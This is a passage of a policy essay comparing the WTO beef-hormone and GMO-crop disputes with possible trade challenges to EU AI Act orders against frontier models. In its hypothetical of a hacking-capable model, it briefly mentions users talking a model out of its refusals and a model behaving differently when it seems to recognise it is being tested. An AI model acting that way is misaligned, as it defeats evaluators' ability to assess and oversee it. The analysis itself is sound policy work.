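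Finally, the EU defended the ban by arguing that the precautionary principle had become a rule of customary international law, which binds states through general practice even without a treaty. The United States called precaution an "approach" and denied that it was law. The judges declined to settle the question. They held that the agreement already reflects precaution in several places, including the right to choose a high level of protection, and that panels should remember that responsible governments tend to be careful when lives are at stake. But they also held that the principle could not override the duty to have a risk assessment.

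The agreement provides for precaution mainly in Article 5.7, which lets a government act provisionally when there is too little evidence for a full risk assessment. The EU had told the panel that it was not relying on that article, so it had to defend a permanent ban with evidence that could at best have supported a temporary one.

The appeal changed most of the panel's reasoning and left the result standing:

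| Question | Panel, 1997 | Appellate Body, 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Must a measure match the international standard? | Yes, unless the government justifies the difference | No |
| Who must make a case first? | The government with the measure | The complainant |
| Must officials show that they considered a risk assessment at the time? | Yes | No |
| Can an assessment cover misuse and poor controls? | No | Yes |
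| Was the ban a disguised restriction on trade? | Yes | No |
| Did a risk assessment support the ban? | No | No |

### The second ban and the second ruling

The EU kept the ban, accepting American and Canadian tariffs in 1999. It also paid for 17 new studies, which a committee of its veterinary scientists reviewed in 1999, 2000 and 2002. In September 2003 it adopted a new directive that split the hormones into two groups. The ban on oestradiol-17β became permanent, based on an assessment that concluded that the hormone damages genes and that no safe dose could be set. The ban on the other five became provisional under Article 5.7 because the EU judged the evidence insufficient.

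The EU then declared that it had complied and asked for an end to the tariffs. The United States and Canada refused. American lawyers later told the appeal judges that the EU had merely "re-packaged" the old ban, according to USTR's *U.S. Oral Statement* (2008). WTO rules provide a compliance proceeding for such disagreements, but the EU assumed it could not start one, and the United States and Canada declined to. In November 2004 the EU instead filed a complaint against the tariffs.

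In March 2008, the new panel found that the revised ban still broke the SPS Agreement, but also that the United States and Canada had acted unlawfully by keeping their tariffs without first bringing a case against the new directive. In *Hormone Ban in Dispute Again*, Böckenförde (2008) called these findings "bizarre and internally contradictory". All three parties appealed.

In its October 2008 report the WTO Appellate Body ruled that tariffs could continue until a WTO proceeding found that the EU had really complied, since a government could otherwise end them just by announcing a new law. It then reversed the findings against the new ban, chiefly because the panel had behaved like a scientific committee. The panel had questioned six experts and sided with the majority, or with whichever opinion struck it as best argued. That was not its job. A panel should take the government's own risk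 assessment and go through it in order:

1. It identifies the scientific basis for the measure, which may be a minority view.
2. It checks that this basis comes from a respected and qualified source and meets the standards of the relevant scientific community.
3. It asks whether the reasoning is objective and coherent, so that the evidence supports the conclusions drawn from it.
4. It decides whether the results sufficiently warrant the measure.

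A panel may consult outside experts on each step, but it should not ask them whether they would have reached the same conclusion. The panel should not have consulted two of its experts, Drs Boisseau and Boobis, because they had taken part in the international evaluations that the EU's scientists were disputing. Cho (2009), in *United States—Continued Suspension of Obligations in the EC-Hormones Dispute*, quotes the judges' view that consulting them was "improper".

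The judges still required specific evidence but made the requirement easier to meet. The EU had to show that residues in meat could contribute to harm. It did not have to separate their effect from that of all the other hormones people are exposed to, or run tests on humans, which would have been unethical. This time the EU also had evidence of misuse, and the judges found that the panel had been wrong to dismiss it. The EU's scientists had reported that misplaced implants and wrong doses could leave hormone levels from twice to several hundred times those in untreated meat.

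In ruling on the five hormones under the provisional ban, the WTO Appellate Body set out the four conditions that Article 5.7 places on provisional measures. The scientific evidence must be insufficient for a risk assessment, and the government must act on the pertinent information it has, seek the missing evidence, and review the measure within a reasonable time. Disagreement among scientists does not by itself make the evidence insufficient, since a government can often still assess the risk.

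The panel had reasoned that because international evaluations already existed for these hormones, only a "critical mass" of new evidence that upset the foundations of existing knowledge could make the old evidence insufficient. The judges thought this far too strict, since credible new work only had to raise doubts about whether the old evidence still allowed an objective assessment. Their example was a 1994 study that measured oestradiol with a test about 100 times more sensitive than the usual one. It found much lower natural levels in young children than scientists had assumed, which might make a small extra dose from meat more important. The panel had dismissed the study because it dealt with only one hormone and its method had not been fully validated.

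After reversing the panel, the judges declined to decide for themselves whether the new ban was lawful, because the panel had made so many errors and the parties still disagreed so sharply about the facts. The 1998 ruling therefore stayed in force, along with both the ban and the tariffs. The judges urged the two sides to start a compliance proceeding without delay.

Böckenförde reports that all the governments claimed victory, but the WTO (2008) recorded that the United States and Canada were disappointed not to get an answer after so much time and money. They never got one from the WTO, because the EU and the United States negotiated a beef quota in 2009 instead.

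### What the judges left to politics

Neither ruling decided whether hormone-treated beef is dangerous, and after 2008 it was clear that no WTO panel should try. The judges also left each government to decide how much risk its people should bear, and the EU said it would accept no avoidable risk from gene-damaging substances deliberately added to food. A government can aim for zero risk under these rulings if it first shows that a specific risk exists.

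Cho, a lawyer at Chicago-Kent College of Law, had argued in earlier work that WTO tribunals should check only whether governments met their procedural obligations and should not judge the substance of the risk science. The 2008 ruling goes some way towards this, but a panel must still judge whether the reasoning is coherent and whether it warrants the measure. Both questions are substantive, and a panel that disliked a ban could probably find fault on either.

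Whether to comply was also a political decision for the EU. It lost in 1998 on a point that more research might have fixed, and its first response was to fund that research. Governments often respond this way when a ban has strong public support, which is reason to doubt that losing a WTO case over an AI rule would by itself lead a government to change the rule.

### Which trade rules reach an AI model

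The SPS Agreement would not apply to frontier AI because it covers only food safety and animal and plant health. Even a model that helped someone make a biological weapon would fall outside it, since the danger would come from the person using the model, not from imported food or animals.

The TBT Agreement covers only goods, so it fits better when a model is built into a product such as a car, a medical device or a robot. The EU notified its draft AI Act to the WTO's committee on technical barriers in 2021, so it accepted that the agreement might cover at least part of the law. Whether the agreement covers a model that customers only download or use over the internet is much less clear. WTO members have argued since the 1990s about whether a download is a good or a service.

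The TBT Agreement has no equivalent of Article 5.1. A technical regulation must not restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate aim, and the listed aims include national security and the protection of human health and safety. A panel would consider scientific and technical information, among other things, but a government need not produce a formal risk assessment. The EU would have found it easier to defend its evidence under this test, and its harder task would have been explaining why labels on hormone-treated beef were not enough.

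Most European customers use American models remotely, so a complaint would most likely rely on the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). Its strongest duties apply only in sectors where a government has promised access. The EU has made broad promises on computer services, but the lists of sectors date from the early 1990s, so a panel would first have to decide which sector a general-purpose model belongs to.

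In the closest precedent, the United States lost to Antigua and Barbuda, which had complained about American laws against online gambling. The Appellate Body held in 2005 that a complete ban on remote supply was equivalent to a quota of zero, which the United States had promised not to impose. The United States could use the same reasoning to complain about a withdrawn model. The EU would reply that it has no quota on AI models and had merely enforced a safety rule that any developer can meet. The EU's argument seems stronger, because the gambling laws shut out a whole kind of service, while an order under the AI Act concerns a single model.

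If a panel found a breach, the EU could rely on the services agreement's exceptions for measures necessary to protect public order, to protect life and health, or to enforce other lawful rules on safety. The EU would then have the burden of proof, whereas in a hormone case the complainant has the initial burden. In the gambling case, the United States persuaded the judges that its laws were necessary to protect public morals, but it lost because it could not show that it applied them equally to American companies taking remote bets on horse races.

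The trade agreements also have exceptions for national security. A government may take action it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests, but only in listed circumstances such as war or another emergency in international relations. In 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a panel ruled for the first time that it could check whether such an emergency existed. Panels in 2022 rejected the American claim that tariffs on steel and aluminium qualified for the exception. A model's skill at hacking, discovered in a routine test, would probably not count as an emergency either, unless a hostile state was already using the model.

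The United States rejects those rulings and maintains that each government alone judges its own security interests. The EU could cite that position against Washington if the United States challenged a European order based on the danger of cyberattacks.

### No court of appeal

American objections to the Appellate Body predate the first Trump administration, which disabled it by blocking every appointment. The United States criticised the 2008 hormone report as judicial lawmaking, as Böckenförde noted at the time, and in 2016 the Obama administration refused one judge a second term over rulings it considered too ambitious. The body needs three members to hear an appeal, and its last member left in November 2020.

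Appeals mattered a great deal in both hormone cases. Without one, if the EU had accepted the 1997 panel report, international food standards would have become close to compulsory, and the finding that the EU had engaged in disguised protectionism would have stood. The 2008 panel's method of counting experts would also have stood. Today either side could block such a report by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members, but nobody could correct it.

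A panel ruling on an AI order could still be useful as an outside opinion, particularly if the two governments agreed beforehand to accept it. But it could not authorise tariffs if the loser appealed. That matters less to the United States, which has Section 301, than to smaller countries that would need the WTO's permission to retaliate legitimately. Since 2021, EU law has also allowed the EU to raise tariffs without a final ruling when the other side blocks a case by appealing.

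Speed would be a problem even with a working court. The first hormone case took about two years from complaint to final ruling. The delay mattered little for beef because the product hadn't changed, but an AI developer would probably have replaced its model by then. Without damages for past losses, winning would help the developer only with the next order.

### The hormone test on a dangerous model

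Suppose an American developer offers a new model in Europe through an API. The AI Office evaluates it with outside experts and finds that it can break into a well-defended company network without human help. The Commission orders the developer to withdraw the model from the EU until it has better safeguards, and Washington objects. The SPS Agreement would not govern the dispute, but no other trade agreement has produced such a detailed test for evidence of danger, and a panel deciding whether the order was "necessary" under the services agreement would ask many of the same questions.

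The comparison initially favours the EU, because Article 3 would give Washington little basis for a complaint. No counterpart to Codex has decided how much hacking ability is acceptable, so Washington could not cite a recognised standard under which the model was safe. The EU could not rely on such a standard either, so its case would depend on its own risk assessment.

Under Article 5.1, the Office would need evidence about this model and this danger. A survey of how criminals use AI, or tests of an older model from the same company, would be like the general cancer studies that failed in 1998. Tests of the right model might also fail if evaluators had removed its safeguards, as they often do to find out the most it can do. European customers would receive the model with its safeguards on, so a developer could fairly object that the Office had not tested the product they would use, just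 as studies of the pure hormone did not assess the meat.

The rulings also answer that objection, because they allow a risk assessment to cover misuse. If the Office showed that ordinary users could talk the model out of its refusals, or that thieves could plausibly steal it, the result without safeguards would become relevant. But the Office would have to investigate these possibilities. The EU lost in 1998 after merely asserting that farmers might break the rules, and by 2002 its scientists had measured what happens when farmers break them.

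A test in a simulated network should be acceptable without waiting for a real attack on a hospital, because the judges did not expect the EU to feed suspect meat to people. It would not be a complete defence that criminals can already get similar help from other models, because a product need only be one of the factors that contribute to the harm. The Commission could also use another body's assessment. If CAISI had tested the model for the American government and reached a similar result, the United States would be disputing evidence from its own government.

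The developer's experts would no doubt disagree with the Office's, but under the 2008 ruling their disagreement would not settle much. A panel would ask whether the Office's evidence came from a qualified source, met the standards of the field and supported the conclusion. The evidence may be weakest on the standards of the field, because methods for evaluating models change within months and two careful teams can get different results by giving a model different tools or more attempts. A well-documented test by a respected laboratory would probably pass, but a public benchmark score might not without an explanation of how it relates to real networks.

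The order must also follow from the findings. Complete withdrawal would be easy to justify if the dangerous ability were available to anyone with an account. It would look excessive if the Office had found the problem only in one feature that the developer could switch off, or if it would be enough to restrict the ability to verified security companies. Article 5.6 of the SPS Agreement partly covers this point by forbidding measures more restrictive than the chosen level of protection requires. The judges never applied that article to the hormone ban because the ban had already failed.

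Article 5.5 could cause the EU more trouble. The Commission would need a reason for acting against this model while leaving others with similar results on the market, as it once needed a reason for tolerating carbadox. The AI Act's later deadline for older models might be one. Under the 1998 ruling, unequal treatment is unlawful only if it results in discrimination or disguised protection. An order would survive if the models left on the market were mostly American, but it would be very hard to defend if the Office had excused a European competitor that was equally good at breaking into networks.

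If the tests were instead inconclusive, perhaps because the model behaved differently when it seemed to recognise that it was being tested, Article 5.7 would suit the situation fairly well. The Commission could order a temporary restriction based on the evidence it had, provided that it kept testing and reviewed the order within a reasonable time. The EU's provisional hormone ban had been in place for five years by the 2008 ruling, which made it hard to call temporary. Restricting a model for a few weeks while testers finished their work would be much easier to defend, and the developer would have a strong reason to cooperate.

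The EU would also have better access to evidence than it had in the hormone case. It could not make American or Canadian drug companies hand over their studies of MGA, but the AI Office can use its legal powers to obtain a developer's documents and access its model. This would make it harder for the EU to claim that it lacked evidence, and for an American complainant to benefit from gaps in what the EU knew.

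The EU's case would be weakest if the Commission ordered a model off the market without evaluating it, as Article 93 of the AI Act seems to allow. In principle, the Commission could issue such an order because the developer failed to file documents or report an incident. If it then defended the order as protection against cyberattacks, it would be in the position the EU was in over MGA in 1998, with a ban in force and no assessment of the danger.

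## Delayed approvals and national refusals: the dispute over genetically modified crops

The EU stopped approving genetically modified crops without a law ordering the halt. From 1999 a group of governments refused to allow new approvals, and the EU's lawyers later told the WTO that no moratorium existed. The hormone ban, by contrast, was a published law, so judges could read the EU's reasons and test them.

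### How five governments stopped approvals

Under the rules of the time, a company that wanted to sell a modified seed or grain applied to one member state, whose authority assessed the risks. If the assessment was favourable and no other government objected, the approval held throughout the EU. If a government did object, the Commission drafted a decision and the member states voted on it. If their ministers failed to act within three months, the Commission could approve the product itself. The main later change, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Agricultural Biotechnology* (2010), moved every assessment to the European Food Safety Authority, while the voting stayed much the same.

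In June 1999 the EU's environment ministers met in Luxembourg to revise these rules. Denmark, Greece, France, Italy and Luxembourg declared they would "take steps to have any new authorisations" suspended until the EU adopted full rules on labelling and tracing modified products. An approval needed 62 of the Council's 87 votes. The five held 30, so they could block any approval on their own.

Seven other governments, including Germany and Spain, issued their own declaration, which eu.dk's *Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999) reprints beside the first. It sounds milder but is stricter, because the seven intended to authorise no product until there was proof that it had no adverse effect on health or the environment. This is the strong version of the precautionary principle, which no product could fully satisfy. Only Britain, Ireland and Portugal signed neither declaration.

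The ministers knew they had no legal basis for a moratorium. Jürgen Trittin, the German environment minister, described the result as "a de facto moratorium, though legally-speaking we cannot call it that", according to Down To Earth's *Moratorium on GMOS* (1999). BioWorld reported that the Commission insisted it had a clear legal duty to keep processing applications. But its spokesman told The Independent that there "isn't and won't be a sufficient majority for new products".

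The five governments needed the Commission's acquiescence to maintain the halt, because the Commission could approve crops when member states failed to reach a majority. It had done so for one maize in January 1997, and the public reaction was fierce. After 1999 it chose not to use the power again. The case summary *EC – Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* records that the WTO panel attributed the halt to the acts and omissions of the five governments, the Commission or both.

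In the three years before the halt in approvals, the United States sold the EU about $300 million of maize a year, mainly to Spain and Portugal. During the halt, sales fell to less than a tenth of that, according to the Congressional Research Service. The EU had already approved one modified maize variety, but American farmers also grew unapproved ones and nobody kept the harvests apart, so a single unapproved variety could shut out the whole crop. American officials also worried that developing countries would follow the EU's example.

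The five got the rules they wanted in 2003, when the EU adopted laws on labelling and traceability. But that December, national representatives still split six to six, with three abstentions, over imports of Bt11, a maize made by the Swiss company Syngenta, as Scott reported in *No lifting of Euro GM ban, yet*. Four of the six governments in favour (Finland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden) had signed the stricter declaration in 1999. Ministers could not agree either, and the Commission approved the maize on its own authority in May 2004.

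### What the panel decided

By then the United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the WTO. They asked for consultations in May 2003, and the WTO established a panel on 29 August. The panel issued its 1,087-page report on 29 September 2006, after the parties had repeatedly asked for more time and the panel had looked for scientific experts.

The complainants challenged an alleged general moratorium on EU approvals, the treatment of 27 particular applications, and the bans individual countries had placed on crops the EU had already approved. The EU "categorically denied" that a moratorium existed, according to WTO (2006), but the panel found that one had existed from June 1999 until at least August 2003, when the panel was set up.

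| Measure | Finding | What the EU had to do |
|---|---|---|
| General halt in approvals | It existed and caused undue delay | End it, if it still existed |
| 27 applications | Undue delay in 24 | Finish any still pending, with a yes or a no |
| Nine national bans | None rested on a risk assessment | Bring them into line with the SPS Agreement |

The panel treated the halt as a way of running the approval procedure rather than as a food safety measure, so the EU did not need a risk assessment to justify it. The panel found that the EU had broken only the duty in Annex C of the SPS Agreement to complete approval procedures "without undue delay". It rejected the complainants' claims that the halt lacked a scientific basis or discriminated against their products.

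A delay was undue if it involved an "unjustifiable loss of time", and the reason for it mattered more than its length. Oliva and Zarrilli (2007) give the example of a modified potato in *WTO Panel Report on the "EC–Biotech" Case*, a note for a UN trade body. The potato's application had been pending for more than seven years, but the complainants had not shown that the delay was undue.

The panel thought the EU could not excuse the general halt by calling its old law inadequate, because the EU could have approved crops on condition that sellers labelled and traced them. It also thought that developing science did not justify the halt. Regulators may take the time they reasonably need, but a regulator who lacks evidence can still decide, for instance by refusing the application. The panel reasoned that without this limit, precaution would "swallow the discipline" of deciding without undue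 delay.

Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg had imposed the national bans under a safeguard clause in EU law that allows a government to restrict an approved crop if new evidence suggests a danger. The EU's scientific committees had assessed these crops favourably, and the panel held that none of the studies the six governments relied on was a risk assessment. The only assessments on record therefore contradicted the bans. The governments could not call the bans provisional under Article 5.7 either, because the evidence had been sufficient for the EU's committees to assess the risk.

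In *European Communities*, a critique of the panel's ruling, Howse and Horn point out that this was awkward for the EU because, to win, its trade lawyers would have had to persuade the panel that their own colleagues in the Commission had misjudged the science. They also thought the 2008 hormone ruling would weaken the panel's reasoning. They were probably right, since under that ruling an existing assessment no longer prevents a government from finding the evidence insufficient.

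The panel did not decide whether modified crops are safe, whether they are "like" ordinary ones in the sense of trade law, or whether the EU may require approval before sale, which the complainants had not disputed. Lim and Lim (2006), in *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations*, written for a campaign group critical of the technology, add that the panel did not review the scientific committees' conclusions either. In its report, *European Communities* (WTO, 2006), the panel called the legal status of the precautionary principle "unsettled" and did not resolve it.

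Lawyers disagreed about whether such a narrow result was worth the effort. Telos' *GMO's, WTO and the EU* (2006), a commentary on the interim findings, calls the public reaction "much ado about little", because the EU had to reach decisions but could still refuse approval. ASIL's *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*, a note by Cho, argues that the panel could have treated the halt as a safety measure and ruled on its scientific basis, a harder question that the panel avoided.

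### Losing the case and keeping the outcome

The EU did not appeal. On 19 December 2006 it told the WTO that it intended to comply but would need time, because the issues were complex and sensitive. The day before, a large majority of member states had voted to let Austria keep its bans on two types of maize, which were among the bans the panel had condemned. Of the 25 governments, only Britain, the Netherlands, the Czech Republic and Sweden supported the Commission's proposal to lift them.

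The Commission had already failed to get national bans lifted in June 2005, when ministers rejected all eight of its proposals, according to a Commission statement reprinted in Times Higher Education's *GMOs* (2005). In 1999, its scientific advisers found no new evidence for Austria's ban, but Reuters reported that the Commission was unlikely to sue soon (Mann, 1999). Suing a government over a popular ban would have been unpleasant, and asking the other governments to overrule the ban didn't work.

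The EU's deadline for complying with the ruling expired in January 2008. The United States asked for permission to retaliate and the EU contested the request, but the two had already agreed to put the arbitration on hold, where it has stayed ever since. USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* still lists the case as "Pending". Charles Grassley, a senior Republican senator from Iowa, a big maize state, preferred a harder line but conceded that retaliation might not succeed. Canada settled in 2009 and Argentina in 2010, in return for meetings with Commission officials twice a year.

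The EU resumed approvals, and at a WTO meeting in December 2010 it counted 34 since August 2003. The American delegate replied that there had been none since August 2010 (WTO, *EC — Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, 2010). Nearly all the approvals were for importing crops or using them in food and feed. The only crop the Commission approved for planting was a starch potato for industrial use, the second modified crop it had cleared for cultivation in twelve years.

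Lieberman and Zito found in *Contested Frames* that modified foods were still not readily available in the EU four years after the WTO ruling. The EU's 2003 laws required a label on most food made from modified crops, even when refining had removed every detectable trace, and many American manufacturers preferred to stay out of the market. The WTO case did not cover labels. Imports of American maize gluten, an animal feed, stopped in 2007 because the EU tolerated no trace of varieties it had not approved.

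The United States had won the right to a decision on each application and mostly got those decisions, but it did not regain its market. EU governments were able to keep most of the old outcome under new procedures, with considerable help from supermarkets and customers who did not want the product. A government that tried the same with a product its citizens were eager to buy would not have that help.

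### National refusal becomes lawful

In 2015 the EU stopped trying to make every country accept the same genetically modified crops in its fields. The Conversation's *Why Europe will let member states opt out of GM crops* explains that countries opposed to the crops had regularly blocked approvals for the whole EU because an approval would also have applied to their own farmers. Under *Directive (EU) 2015/412*, the EU would continue to assess and approve crops centrally, but each government could decide whether its farmers might plant them.

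A government can refuse the planting of a modified crop in two ways. While an application is pending, it can ask the company to leave its territory out, and if the company does not object within 30 days, the approval excludes that country. Later, it can pass a ban of its own, after giving the Commission 75 days to comment on a draft. The grounds may include land use, farm policy, social and economic effects, or the cost of keeping modified and ordinary crops apart, so a government no longer has to claim a danger that the EU's scientists did not find. The grounds must not conflict with the EU's scientific assessment. The law covers only planting, and the EU still decides on imports.

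Nineteen countries had opted out of growing genetically modified crops in all or part of their territory by October 2015. None of the five countries then growing modified maize opted out, so the opt-outs did not change what farmers planted, according to AgroPages' *19 European countries restricted the cultivation of GE crops* (2015). Germany asked the companies to exclude all its territory, and none objected, according to *National prohibitions*, a page from the German food safety authority, BVL. The directive largely legalised bans that the Commission had already tolerated, even though its scientific advisers had found them unjustified (World Grain's *19 E.U. nations opt out of GM crop cultivation*).

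The opt-out made national refusals lawful but did little for planting elsewhere. One authorised variety covered about 102,000 hectares in Spain and Portugal, 1% of the EU's maize area, according to US Department of Agriculture figures quoted in Genetic Literacy Project's *USDA* (2021). Import decisions still follow the old pattern. Fertilizer Daily's *EU clears four genetically engineered crops for import* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the member states again produced no qualified majority for or against four crops, so the Commission had to authorise them itself. Austria had banned one of the four, a maize called T25, before the WTO case.

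### Where delay could come from in AI

A modified crop stays off the market until the EU approves it, so five governments could keep crops out by delaying decisions. Under the AI Act, a slow AI Office benefits the developer, because a frontier model stays on sale until the Commission acts. A complainant at the WTO would also have no backlog of applications to cite, since general-purpose models need no authorisation. The services agreement requires governments to handle applications within a reasonable time, but only for services that need authorisation.

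Developers can still choose to launch late in Europe, and several have. Apple brought its AI features to European iPhones in spring 2025, about five months after the American launch, a delay it had blamed on the EU's competition rules for large platforms. OpenAI released its video generator Sora in December 2024 and opened it to EU users at the end of February 2025. Meta went further with Llama 4, a family of models that customers can download and run themselves. Its April 2025 licence did not allow people and companies based in the EU to do so, though Europeans could use products that others had built on the models. When Meta first withheld models of this kind, in 2024, it complained that European regulation was unpredictable.

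The Apple and Meta cases resemble that of the American food companies that avoided Europe after 2004. They leave a complaining government with a similar problem, because a company's own decision not to sell is not a trade measure. But they are poor evidence about safety rules. Apple's complaint was about competition law, and Meta had long argued with data protection authorities over training on Europeans' posts. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not apply to anyone until August 2025.

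OpenAI launched GPT-5 in Europe and America at the same time, five days after those duties began. That is mildly reassuring, but companies have faced fines only since August 2026, and a few months is too short a period to show whether the risk of a fine makes them delay launches.

The AI Office's requests for information could become a hidden approval system. The requests it has sent since August 2026 do not suspend sales. But if officials informally told developers that they should answer every question before their next launch, and developers complied, Europe would again have a de facto moratorium, with no document to prove it. The 2006 WTO panel had to infer the earlier moratorium from ministers' declarations and a series of stalled applications. An AI developer could resist more easily than a seed company could, because it could launch anyway and the Commission would have to issue a formal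 order to stop it.

European customers might also have to wait for US approval. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that required licences to export the weights (the trained parameters) of the most powerful closed models, and limited exports of advanced AI chips. It exempted 18 partners from most of these restrictions, but only ten of the EU's 27 member states were among them. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, two days before companies had to comply. The licence requirement would have covered copies of a model, but not ordinary use over the internet.

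The American government has since moved closer to the release decision by asking developers for early access to new models. The Senate's draft bill includes a power to block launches, so if it became law, a European hospital or bank could have to wait for American approval. The crop dispute is no guide to that situation, because the exporting country wanted its product sold as fast as possible.

### Which level of government refuses

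In the crop dispute, the Commission represented the EU at the WTO but could not deliver what it promised there, because the member states voted on the bans. Member states have no such vote on general-purpose AI models, where the Commission acts alone.

National authorities can still refuse AI products under other laws. Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data in March 2023, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks. The same authority blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025, and it needed no permission from Brussels either time. The AI Act also has a clause, similar to the old safeguard for crops, that lets a national authority provisionally ban an AI system (a product built on a model) that presents a risk. If another country objects, the Commission decides whether the ban was justified. Ministers do not vote, so they could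 not keep a ban in place as they did Austria's.

An opt-out like the one from 2015 would suit AI badly. A maize field stays in one country, but a firm in Vienna could buy software from Munich that ran on a model Austria had refused. Italy's orders worked because they concerned a consumer service that could identify Italian users, and they would have been much harder to apply to a model inside other companies' products.

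In the United States, refusals may come from the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year bar on state AI laws from a budget bill, and Congress has not passed such a bar since. American negotiators therefore could not guarantee Europe a single light national standard. Under the statute that brought the WTO agreements into American law, the federal government can sue to strike down a state law that breaks them, and no one else can. But suing California for the benefit of a foreign government would be at least as unpleasant for Washington as suing Austria was for the Commission.

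EU member states refused genetically modified products that the EU had approved, whereas American states are adding legal duties on frontier AI because the federal government has declined to impose them. None of the three state laws on frontier AI lets a state keep a model off the market. California came close in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

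The independence of US states is therefore less of a threat to cooperation on AI safety than the national crop bans were to trade. It would undermine a transatlantic deal not to regulate AI, but it would help a deal on incident reporting, since state law already requires reports like those the AI Act requires. Such a deal would be difficult to carry out because California's developers send their incident reports to the state's emergency services office, and a federal negotiator would have to ask the state before sharing them with the EU's AI Office.

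## Regulating how a product is made or what it does

The EU's approval procedure, food labels and national bans applied to genetically engineered crops, but mostly not to crops with similar traits bred in other ways. European farmers can grow oilseed rape that breeders made able to survive a particular weedkiller by exposing plant cells to a chemical that causes random mutations. It needed no EU safety approval as a modified crop, but rape that survives a weedkiller because of an inserted gene needs a full assessment and a vote.

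European law on genetically modified crops is process-based, meaning that special rules apply because of how a product is made. American officials preferred product-based regulation, which depends on what the finished product contains and does. Laws on frontier AI involve the same choice between regulating how a model is made and regulating what it does.

### Two triggers for crops

The 1986 White House framework left genetically modified crops to existing agencies and laws, and treated genetic engineering as no more dangerous in itself than other ways of breeding plants. According to *Between Risk and Precaution*, an article in the *Journal of Risk Research*, American regulators defined the risks in biophysical terms and concluded that most modified crops posed no substantially different kind of danger, so they saw no need for special limits on selling them.

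How a plant was modified also mattered in the United States, though by accident. The Department of Agriculture took its authority over modified plants from a law on plant pests, and early genetic engineers often used DNA from a bacterium or virus that attacks plants, which brought their work under that law. In 2011 the department decided it had no power over a lawn grass engineered to survive weedkiller, because the company had used no pest DNA and had shot the gene into the plant's cells on metal particles.

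The EU's directives of 1990 and 2001 covered any organism whose genetic material had been altered "in a way that does not occur naturally". The 2003 laws required companies to tell each buyer in the supply chain that a product came from a modified crop, and to keep the records for five years. Companies must label a product when more than 0.9% of an ingredient comes from such a crop. This rule applies to refined oil from modified soya but not to milk from cows that ate the soya.

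A process trigger is useful when regulators don't yet know what might go wrong, because they can examine everything made by the new method without having to list the dangerous traits in advance. It is also easy to apply, since a company knows from its laboratory records whether it used the method. *Between Risk and Precaution* adds an argument from Levidow, Carr and Wield, three scholars of the European disputes, that precaution is a way of learning under uncertainty. Regulators approve a product in stages and can reconsider at each one, instead of granting a single permanent approval.

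The weakness of regulating how a product is made is that the method may reveal little about the danger, as with the two kinds of oilseed rape. In *Technological Risks (GMO, Gene Editing), What Is the Problem With Europe?*, a hostile account, the French plant scientist Kuntz (2020) calls the EU's definition meaningless. Kuntz blames it for giving the impression that modified organisms were "intrinsically different and risky" just as mad cow disease had made shoppers distrustful. On this view, the legal category helped create the fear that was later used to justify it.

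Product-based regulation focuses effort where the danger is, but it works only if someone knows which properties to check and an agency has legal power over them. The lawn grass escaped review because it did not fit an existing category, even though nobody had shown that it was harmless.

### How gene editing overtook the EU's definition

The EU defined genetically modified organisms before scientists had CRISPR, a 2012 tool that lets breeders change a plant's DNA at a chosen point, often without leaving foreign DNA behind. In March 2018 the US Department of Agriculture said it would not regulate edited plants that breeders could have produced by traditional methods. Four months later the EU's Court of Justice held that the rules on genetically modified organisms in principle cover organisms obtained by mutagenesis, the deliberate alteration of an organism's own genes. Only older mutagenesis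 methods with a long safety record stayed exempt. A breeder who irradiated seeds and got thousands of unknown mutations therefore needed no authorisation, but one who used CRISPR to change a single letter of DNA did.

The rule was also hard to enforce. The EU's network of reference laboratories reported in 2019 that a test might find an edit if inspectors knew what to look for, but could not show whether gene editing or a natural mutation had produced it.

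The reform took years to become law. Ministers asked for a study in 2019, the Commission proposed a law in July 2023, and Parliament and the Council adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1388 on 17 June 2026. According to the European Commission, the regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028, and edited plants stay under the old rules until then. The Commission must still adopt the detailed rules needed to implement it.

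The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) sets out the regulation's two categories. Category 1 is for plants with a small number of changes that conventional breeding could have produced. Once officials have verified this, the plant is exempt from most of the law on genetically modified organisms, and only the seed bag needs a label. Category 2 is for plants with more complex changes. These still require risk assessment, authorisation, tracing and labelling, and each country can refuse to allow their cultivation. Plants edited to tolerate weedkillers or to produce a known insecticide can't enter category 1, however small the change.

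A Parliament press release, reposted in Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*, called this a shift towards regulating plants by "what they finally look like genetically and not how they were made". That is partly right, because the test for category 1 does concern the plant itself. But whether a breeder needs the test still depends on how the plant was made, and organic farmers may not use edited plants of either category. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) also notes that the EU still has no equivalent route for edited farm animals or microorganisms.

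The new categories also apply to imports, so from 2028, ten years after the court's ruling, the EU and the United States should treat many edited crops alike. The wider dispute over modified crops will continue because crops with genes from unrelated species stay under the old law.

### Computation and capability

For frontier AI models, the process-based trigger is a compute threshold, meaning a rule applies once the developer has used more than a set amount of computation in training. Laws count this computation in floating-point operations, which are individual additions or multiplications. A capability threshold is product-based because it depends on what the model can do, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon.

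The EU's formal test is based on capability. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model presents a systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Commission's *General FAQ* explains as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. A model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), but its developer can contest this with evidence about what the model can do. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as a systemic risk, using criteria that include benchmark results and the number of business users.

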